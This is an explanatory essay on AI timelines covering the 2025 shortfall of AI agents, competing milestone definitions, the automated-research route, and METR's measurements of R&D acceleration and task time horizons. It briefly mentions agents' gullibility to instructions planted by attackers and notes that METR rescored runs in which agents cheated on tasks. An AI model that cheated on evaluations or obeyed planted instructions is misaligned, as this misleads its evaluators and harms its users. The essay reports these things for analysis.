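# What the 2025 gap between AI agent promises and results implies for AI timelines

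## What was promised for 2025, what arrived, and why it bears on timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a particular milestone. Forecasters usually express it as a probability distribution over dates, but they often quote only the median, the date by which they think the milestone has a 50% chance of being reached. Someone who gives a milestone a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2035 and 80% by 2050 has a median of 2035. Another forecaster with the same median might give it a 25% chance by 2028, and would have much more reason to prepare early.

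Many people shortened their AI timelines in 2025 and then lengthened them, and the performance of AI agents was one of the main reasons. An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. An agent asked about a trip could open the airline's site, compare fares and buy the ticket, while a chatbot would only write an answer. At the start of 2025, company leaders said that agents would begin to take on real work that year. By December, professional programmers were using them daily, but agents for most other work remained unreliable.

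The milestone in these arguments is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast on AI, describes it as a machine that can do all the intellectual work humans can. Forecasters do not share one definition, and some speakers offer none. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, announced in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Normal Tech's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no particular threshold of capability would mark the arrival of AGI.

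The term "transformative AI" avoids part of this trouble because it refers to AI's effect, a change in the economy or the pace of science on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. A system might match human experts for years before firms reorganised around it, so evidence of slow adoption could push back a forecast of transformative AI without changing a forecast of AGI.

### The promises of January 2025

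In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies" that year. He added that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but did not explain what that understanding was.

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was more concrete at Davos on 21 January. He expected ChatGPT to go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out forms and getting a restaurant reservation, and had "no question" that OpenAI would manage this (Axios, *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says*, 2025). According to a newsletter Axios (2025) sent the next day, he thought ChatGPT would probably do these chores that same year.

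Other executives went further. Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who expected AI in 2025 to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can do. Marcus also writes that the industry had led customers to expect agents that would shop, book travel, organise calendars and track finances. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

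The confidence had a technical basis. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions or programming tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did on the successful attempts. According to 80,000 Hours, people in the industry hoped that skill at checkable problems would carry over to messier work in which success is hard to verify. They had a precedent in earlier training to follow instructions, which had carried over surprisingly well to almost everything users asked for.

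Some observers doubted these promises from the start. Marcus predicted on 1 January 2025 that companies would hype agents endlessly that year and that the agents would be "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. The programmer Simon Willison was also doubtful, and began the year thinking that agents would not happen. He thought nobody would solve what he calls their gullibility, the tendency of language models to believe any text they are given, including instructions planted by an attacker.

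### What had arrived by December

Agents did well at programming. Anthropic released Claude Code quietly in February 2025, as the second item in an announcement about a new model. It is a coding agent, which Willison (2025) describes in his review of the year as a system that writes code, runs it, inspects the results and tries again. In May, OpenAI and Google launched agents that work on a programming task unattended and return a proposed change to the code. By the end of the year all the major AI companies had released a coding agent, and Willison was using one of Anthropic's almost daily. The other field in which he says agents caught on is search, where a user asks a research question and the agent spends a few minutes gathering sources for a report.

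In June, Altman counted the promise as kept. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that 2025 had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work", and gave computer code as his example.

The assistant that could take over any chore did not appear. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in the summer, with a virtual computer on which it could browse websites, download files and run commands. The computer scientist Cal Newport reports in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this agent spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. At the start of December, Altman told OpenAI's staff to put off work on autonomous agents and advertising and concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). This instruction is weak evidence about what agents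 could do, because rivals were putting pressure on ChatGPT at the time, but it does suggest that OpenAI did not yet feel it had to defend its position in general agents.

Newport concluded that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees that the industry had said would start arriving in 2025. Marcus, writing in the summer, judged that no agent was reliable outside very narrow uses and doubted that language models would ever be the basis for a reliable one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he used coding agents daily and found them impressive. But he said that agents could not yet do the work of an employee or an intern and would need about a decade to get there.

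Newport's account makes 2025 look emptier than it was by placing Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in "previous years", as achievements that had raised hopes for 2025. Claude Code and the Codex agent that Willison describes both came out in 2025. Of the January statements, Altman's held up better than Weil's. Altman had said only that the first agents "may" join the workforce, which is hard to refute and arguably came true for software. Weil had named two ordinary chores, and the product fell short on chores of that kind.

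Marcus points out that a task with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances to go wrong, which explains part of the difference between coding and other work. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, errors are independent and it never recovers from one, it will finish a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures rise to about 82% and 61%. A coding agent can avoid some of these failures because it can run the program, see the error message and repair the mistake, whereas an agent that books the wrong flight gets no such message. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a computer can mark millions of attempts at a programming task but has no comparable way to mark attempts at organising an event.

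Coding agents were still changing at the end of 2025. Karpathy thought they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* (2026). In February he went further, saying in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026) that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". That is hard to reconcile with his own daily use of them in October, and he acknowledged "a number of asterisks". He was also speaking only of programming. Still, a verdict on agents from the autumn of 2025 describes systems that programmers had largely replaced within a few months.

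### Two readings of the gap

Some people took the year as evidence that AI systems are far from general. They reasoned that firms would find uses for a model with the abilities of a capable office worker, as they do for a new employee, so the lack of uses outside coding shows that abilities are missing. Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress* that "Economic diffusion lag is cope for missing capabilities", rejecting the explanation that adoption is slow because any technology takes time to spread through the economy. He argues that the tasks in a job differ from person to person and from day to day, so training a fixed set of skills into a model will not automate even one job. Human recruits improve in their first months on a job, and the models of 2025 did not. Skill in maths and coding also failed to carry over to booking a flight. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours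 that this had lengthened his timeline, because that kind of transfer had been one plausible route to very fast progress. Patel still expects AGI within a decade or two, so the sceptical reading is compatible with dates that most people would call soon.

Others expected use to rise as agents improved. Coding agents got better throughout the year, and the research group METR found that the longest software tasks the best models could complete half the time grew from under half an hour of human work to several hours. In its January 2026 review, 80,000 Hours found that AI had become a bit more useful every month for years, while opinion swung from excitement to gloom. Its update the following month described how steady improvement can produce sudden adoption, since hardly anyone uses a tool that fails too often to be worth the trouble, and many people take it up at once when it starts saving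 them time. On this view, low use of general agents in 2025 shows that they had not reached that point, but not how far they were from it. The companies had also kept finding something new to scale up whenever an older method stopped producing gains, though 80,000 Hours acknowledges that nobody knows whether they will do so again.

The disagreement is mostly about whether progress on well-specified, checkable work predicts progress on messier work. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (July 2026), the podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, still ranked the nature of the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

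### Shortfall and friction

Both readings start from the observation that people did not use general agents much, which can have two quite different causes. Restaurant booking, one of Weil's examples, illustrates both. Suppose a woman asks an agent to reserve a table for four on Friday evening. The agent opens the restaurant's page, cannot work the menu for choosing a time, and gives up after ten minutes. This is a capability shortfall, meaning that the agent cannot do the work well enough even with access, data and permission. Now suppose the agent could easily make the booking, but the woman has not connected it to her calendar and does not want to give it her card details, and the restaurant's site blocks automated visitors. She makes the reservation herself. This is deployment friction, meaning that the agent could do the work, but integration, rules, habits, trust or the effort and expense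 of change keep people from using it.

Even willing users face considerable friction with agents. Using a chatbot takes little more than typing. *Why don’t people care about AI agents yet*, from the newsletter Forward Future, points out that people who use agents have to connect accounts, grant permissions, define workflows, supervise the results and trust software to act for them.

A survey of how many people book restaurants through agents would record zero whether the agents can't do the task or friction keeps people from using them, but the two causes have different implications for timelines. A shortfall in capability bears directly on how far the systems are from AGI. Friction bears on deployment lag, the time between an AI system being able to do a kind of work and its wide use for that work, so it matters most for milestones that depend on wide use. A shortfall can also add to friction,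 since an agent that makes mistakes gives its user a good reason to withhold card details.

Anyone revising a forecast in light of 2025 therefore needs to start by settling which milestone they are forecasting, because that determines whether adoption is relevant at all. The next steps are to estimate the trend in what agents can do and check it against their results on realistic work. The forecaster can then estimate how much of the low use reflects the time people normally take to adopt a new technology, and divide the rest between adoption friction and shortfalls in what agents can do. Only then can they set a new probability or median, which they can compare with how public forecasts moved during 2025 and how those revisions fared in 2026.

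## Choosing the milestone, and whether it depends on broad adoption

Depending on the forecaster, "AGI by 2035" may mean that a single system passes a set of tests, that an AI company could do without its researchers, or that the economy grows at more than twice its usual rate. General-purpose agents' poor performance in 2025 has different implications for each of these milestones.

Low use of AI agents is direct evidence about a milestone that includes wide use. It is only indirect evidence about a milestone defined by ability alone, since adoption friction may explain some of the low use. It isn't evidence about a milestone that requires neither wide use nor the abilities that general agents lacked.

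### Six milestones

Two of the most quoted AGI forecasts come from Metaculus, a website on which volunteers predict the answers to public questions. The older is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which resolves when a single unified system passes four tests. The system must pass a text-only Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell programs from people by typing to them. It must score 90% or more on a demanding version of the Winograd schema challenge, which tests whether the solver can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. It must match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must also learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms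 in less than 100 hours of play. In March 2025 the forecasters' median date was October 2026, with a quarter of the probability before September 2025 and a quarter after May 2029.

The website's question about the first *general* AI system is much harder to satisfy. The Turing test lasts two hours, and the judges try to trip the system up and may send images and audio. The system must average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, from instructions written for people. An AI that could do every office job would not satisfy the question if it could not assemble the model car, so news about browser agents has little to do with when the question will resolve.

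The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *AI 2027* scenario, says its Automated Coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the best human researchers in the world with no AI (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). Its Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. A company could have any of these systems running internally before selling access to anyone.

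An economic threshold, by contrast, does depend on broad adoption. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, proposed in 2025 to watch for economic growth above 5% a year for several years in a row. Firms could hardly produce that much growth without using AI on an enormous scale.

| Milestone | Does it require wide use? | What weak use of general agents in 2025 tells a forecaster |
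|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No. One system passes four tests | Nothing, or close to it |
| General AI (Metaculus) | No. One system passes four tests, including robotic assembly | Nothing about the robot; slight indirect evidence about the long Turing test |
| Automated Coder | Only among one company's engineers | Nothing. Coding agents are the relevant evidence, and programmers did use them |
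| Superhuman AI Researcher | Only inside one company | Indirect evidence, because research takes some of the same planning and judgement |
| AI able to do all white-collar work | No. Ability is enough | Indirect evidence, and the strongest for any ability milestone, because agents failed at this very kind of work |
| Growth above 5% a year | Yes | Direct evidence |

The indirect entries carry weight only so far as capability shortfall, and not friction, kept people from using the agents.

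The choice of milestone can also change one person's date by years even if their view of the technology stays the same. Matthew Barnett, who debated his colleague Erdil at length at Epoch in 2025, put economic growth above 5% about 10 to 15 years away and growth of 30% about 20 years away. Even assuming human-level systems, he gave 30% growth only a 70–80% chance, and his remaining doubt was about economics.

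### The research route

The forecasts with the earliest dates rely on an argument in which public use of agents plays almost no part. In this argument, AI companies automate their own research first, the research goes faster, and the resulting systems become good at nearly everything before most firms have changed how they work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict agents doing AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

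The argument starts from the claim that AI will come to do most of the AI research inside a few companies. This requires adoption only by the companies' own staff. They are mostly programmers, their code and experiment logs are already on machines that an agent can access, and they can try a new model months before customers can. They face little of the friction that keeps a diner from giving an agent her card details.

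It then needs automated research to speed up progress a great deal, but a given speed-up in research produces a smaller speed-up in overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR calculates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall progress to double. She treats a model's capability as the product of training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training) and a multiplier for how much better algorithms have made each unit of compute. The growth rates of two multiplied quantities add. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old growth, compute supplied the rest, and compute keeps growing as before, then algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *m* such that (1 − *s*) + *s·m* = 2, which gives *m* = 1 + 1/*s*. That factor is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if they supplied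 two-thirds. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not account for the whole speed-up.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes a simple Cobb–Douglas relation, in which the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. Without extra compute, speeding up algorithmic progress two- to threefold then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers find the easy improvements first, sustaining the faster pace takes an ever larger labour uplift. She estimates, very uncertainly, that the requirement is now about tenfold. This means that every researcher would get ten working days for each day that passes in the outside world, which is a much stronger condition than giving each one nine assistants.

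Better models raise the effective amount of research labour, which helps produce still better models, but each new improvement is also harder to find. If the feedback is strong enough to outpace the growing difficulty, progress compounds, and Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation then reaches superintelligence within a year. Otherwise, progress settles at a steady rate that is higher than before, and the research route shortens the timeline much less.

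Finally, the faster progress has to produce broad capability. Researchers who have become very good at improving models must build models that can also handle a sales negotiation or an insurance claim, although the companies have had little practice data from either. This step received the least attention in early versions of the argument, and the performance of general agents in 2025 casts the most doubt on it.

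### The case for broad automation first

Erdil and Barnett argued for the opposite order in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, saying that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary labour throughout the economy and only a small part from research. The same year they founded a company, Mechanize, with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch who holds a similar view.

Part of their case is that wages for ordinary work make up a far larger share of the economy than research spending, so a company with a capable agent has more to gain by selling it to everyone than by keeping it for its own research. The AI companies might answer that they can do both, and that a lead in research is worth more to them than research's share of national income suggests.

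The more important part concerns abilities. A researcher reads code and solves equations, but she also keeps a project on course for months, copes with unfamiliar software, persuades colleagues to give her machine time, and notices when a result is too good to be true. An AI with all of these skills could already do many other jobs. On this view, full automation of research comes late, and by then agents would be widespread, with visible effects on the economy. Slow adoption of general agents in 2025 would then be evidence about research automation too, because both depend on the same abilities.

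Erdil also argued from evolution, using a version of Moravec's paradox. People differ enormously in mathematical ability but hardly at all in walking or doing everyday errands, which suggests that natural selection has worked on these everyday skills for a very long time and that they are harder than they look. He also thought that earlier breakthroughs in games, language and maths had depended on compute growing by about nine orders of magnitude in a decade. He expected perhaps three more orders of magnitude by the end of the 2020s, enough for a breakthrough in one more domain, which might not be the one that matters.

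Their argument is strong against AI replacing researchers completely but weaker against AI speeding up their work. An agent that writes and debugs the code for an experiment saves a researcher time even if it can't tell a promising idea from a dull one. If Erdil and his colleagues are right that experiment compute and the missing skills are tight bottlenecks, partial automation should change the pace of progress very little, whereas if the research route is right, the pace should pick up while agents are still visibly incomplete.

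### Four ways adoption could still matter

A forecaster who accepts the research route may be tempted to ignore adoption altogether. Four links between the two deserve a check first.

Revenue pays for compute, and experiment compute is half of Cotra's formula for algorithmic progress. If total revenue fell, or investors became less willing to lend against it, the research route would slow. But the revenue does not have to come from general agents, such as ones that book flights. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, after growing 3.2-fold the year before. The lack of general agents in 2025 therefore did not leave any company short of money for research.

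Deployment could also supply training data. A million agents working in offices would generate records of how offices work and where agents go wrong, and a company without them has to get that knowledge some other way. This is barely a problem for automating research, because the company's own staff provide examples every day. It is a real problem for other kinds of work. Companies can pay professionals to write practice tasks, or build simulated workplaces for agents to practise in, which is the business Mechanize went into. Neither method has an obvious way to reproduce the many odd cases that turn up in a working insurance office. Limited deployment in 2025 is therefore a mild reason to expect a longer passage from skilled research to broad capability, but no reason to expect research automation to take longer.

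The most common worry is that weak general agents reflect a deeper limitation, and that an agent that cannot use a drop-down menu will not be able to run a research programme. Erdil's example was a puzzle by Colin Fraser in which an agent can earn $3 by finding a password hidden in one of ten files, but pays $1 for each file it opens. The sensible choice is not to play, yet the models he described opened files anyway and lost money. Erdil took such failures, in systems that could recall obscure theorems, as a sign that something central was missing. Barnett agreed that agents got stuck in "dumb loops", but thought developers might fix this within a few years, as they had overcome earlier limits once they found a method that improved with scale.

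Dwarkesh Patel's version is harder to answer. The models lack what he calls continual learning, the ability to improve on the job. Supporters of the research route reply that automated researchers will discover how to provide it. Patel finds it implausible that systems without a child's basic learning ability would succeed on a problem that people have failed to solve for decades.

The order of milestones used by Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, suggests an answer to Patel's objection. AI first automates coding, then gets better at choosing which experiments to run, which his group calls research taste. Until the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, humans lead the search for a continual learning method, with much more code and many more finished experiments per week than before, so an AI that cannot learn doesn't have to invent learning by itself. Patel could fairly reply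 that research involves learning from many failed attempts, which is the skill at issue. His objection therefore counts against a fully automated laboratory that appears before continual learning does. It has less force against a large speed-up of human research, which might find continual learning sooner than he expects.

Finally, research takes more than code. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. METR's Thomas Kwa, in a July note summarised in METR's *Notes*, argued from standard economic assumptions that this implies an uplift to individual researchers from coding agents of above 2x, which would be large but far less than eightfold. When evaluators let agents attempt whole AI research projects in the summer of 2026, the researchers who judged the results rejected both papers outright. The agents had managed the engineering,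 but they misjudged what is worth publishing, responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design, were bad at backing out of dead ends, kept poor track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. The office agents of 2025 had the same general failings, which are the best reason to count that year as some evidence against an early Superhuman AI Researcher.

### Evidence from late 2026

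The strongest test so far of whether partial automation speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers a single company. METR had unusual access to Anthropic, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

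METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

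The result depends a good deal on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on public models alone, one could argue that the trend was unchanged except for a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. Adding the recent internal models rules out that interpretation. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

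For a forecaster, the cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because only a speed-up that comes from AI can reinforce itself. METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thinks other factors probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025. From the size of the acceleration and METR's 80% estimate, Lifland and colleagues calculate a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which led them to shorten their forecasts sharply. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". A doubling of progress under those conditions matches the research route's prediction and counts against the idea that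 missing skills hold everything back until an agent has all of them.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% figure. METR also says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both quite unsure how to put it together. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

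In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Cotra, who did not see the unredacted report, went further. She thinks progress has already met the policy's standard for "dramatic" acceleration, which is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, for reasons plausibly traceable to AI. She also notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, close to the tenfold her model requires. Such self-reports are poor evidence, since developers in a METR experiment from the first half of 2025 believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

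A rival explanation, which doesn't depend on coding agents, is that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 may have been a one-off gain that OpenAI had already had. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* finds an earlier break in the trend in April 2024, when growth in the best score on its index rose by 90%, at roughly the time that reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning took hold. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that this break was really OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's came in late 2025, was about the same size, and let it catch up. If reinforcement learning had doubled the pace of the whole field and coding agents had then doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it once did, and it is not.

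This explanation fits the 1.4 figure for all developers well, and it implies that the acceleration would not tend to compound. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI is the main cause *now*, though that judgement allows for other causes at the start and rests on evidence outsiders cannot see. The two explanations predict different trends over the next year, since a one-off gain gives a steady slope and AI-driven research should give a slope that increases. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in that time.

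Google DeepMind, with similar tools, gave a different account in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety and security report on the model of that name, reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also reports that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. Decrypt reported at the time that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

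On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article explains the term as AI systems that help scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors, which is compatible with the October finding about components. But if that help is a *major* factor in faster progress, it is harder to reconcile with no significant acceleration. Either the position changed within weeks, or the two statements use different standards. The lab also had an incentive to find no runaway process in a safety report and to suggest one in an interview about its busy release schedule. The October report deserves more weight because it is a formal assessment, but it is also older.

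Experiments could settle some of this, but they have become difficult to run. METR's 2025 study compared tasks done with and without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR began a larger version in August 2025, developers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helped those developers most, so the data understated its effect. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who volunteered, and time records became unreliable for people who ran several agents at once.

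The replacement design avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot published on 30 November 2026, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model, Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

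Random assignment removes the doubt over self-reports, and a fixed task removes the doubt over who chooses which work to do with AI. However, the pilot measures only the gain from one model to a better one, not the uplift from having any AI at all. Shortening a script's running time is also a very easy goal to check, and agents have always done best at goals of that sort. The 1.8 applies to labour. If it held for all research work, it would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress by about 1.3 under Cotra's square-root assumption, on top of whatever Opus 4.6 had already added. The result is therefore compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, but a single task cannot establish that estimate.

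## Reading the trend in task length

Participants in METR's pilot had eight hours to finish a task with AI's help. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, also uses human working hours, but to rate the difficulty of tasks that agents do alone. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which it should succeed with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours, because agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

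The horizon is attractive for forecasting milestones that depend on ability because it has grown at a fairly regular rate since 2019 and its unit makes sense to people who have never seen a benchmark. A forecaster can choose a task length that seems to matter, such as a year of work, and calculate when the trend would reach it.

### How METR measures it

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity whose results a program can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) combined two existing benchmarks with 66 new, shorter tasks. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which is less affected by one very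 slow attempt than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its quality checks.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next steps. Staff connect the model to a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and passes back their results, and fix any spurious failures on a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each main task six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them.

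For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve to these results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve gives the probability of success as

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The slope β determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracketed ratio is 1 and the probability is one half. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

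GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted from METR's report. Those two numbers are enough to recover the whole curve:

β = ln 4 / ln(137/25) = 1.386 / 1.701 ≈ 0.81

Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. For a one-hour task, (60/137)^0.81 is about 0.51, so the probability of success is 1/1.51, or 66%. For an eight-hour task, the same term is about 2.8, and the probability falls to 26%. GPT-5 could sometimes do a full day's work, but a user who wanted a 90% success rate had to limit it to tasks of about nine minutes.

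The curve is less trustworthy far from the 50% point. Taken literally, it puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish horizons at that level, because estimating them would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones would distort the result. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. The success rate then halves each time the task's length grows by one 50% horizon, so the horizon is a half-life. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would finish only 9% of eight-hour tasks, about a third of what the logistic curve predicts.

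An agent's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents finish some tasks above their horizon and fail others well below it, so the description of the horizon in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* as the longest task a model can complete is convenient but inaccurate. Employers have to check all of an agent's work unless they know in advance which tasks it always gets right.

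### The record through 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon of any available model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. He had thought there were reasonable arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached less than a third of that, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before but had not jumped.

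METR measured a time horizon on software tasks of 56 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. By December it had measured 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure that METR's David Rein discusses in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The horizon therefore grew about fivefold in the same year that general-purpose agents disappointed.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released a revised suite with 228 tasks instead of 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The agents had not changed, and nearly all of the difference came from the new mix of tasks and from chance variation between runs. These changes in the estimates made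 the trend look steeper.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days (95% interval 162–223) | 196 days, using the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| Released since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of starting year affects the estimated doubling time more than the choice of task suite does. Fitting all the data gives a doubling every six and a half months, usually rounded to seven, while fitting only the data from 2024 onward gives a doubling every three. The longer record averages over a change of pace that probably happened. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in METR's trend to October 2024, six months after the break in Epoch AI's own index. But the shorter record relies on a handful of models, and METR gives no confidence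 interval for it.

In spring 2026 the revised suite also became too limited to measure the most capable models reliably. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on The Decoder's reporting, gives the model's result as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

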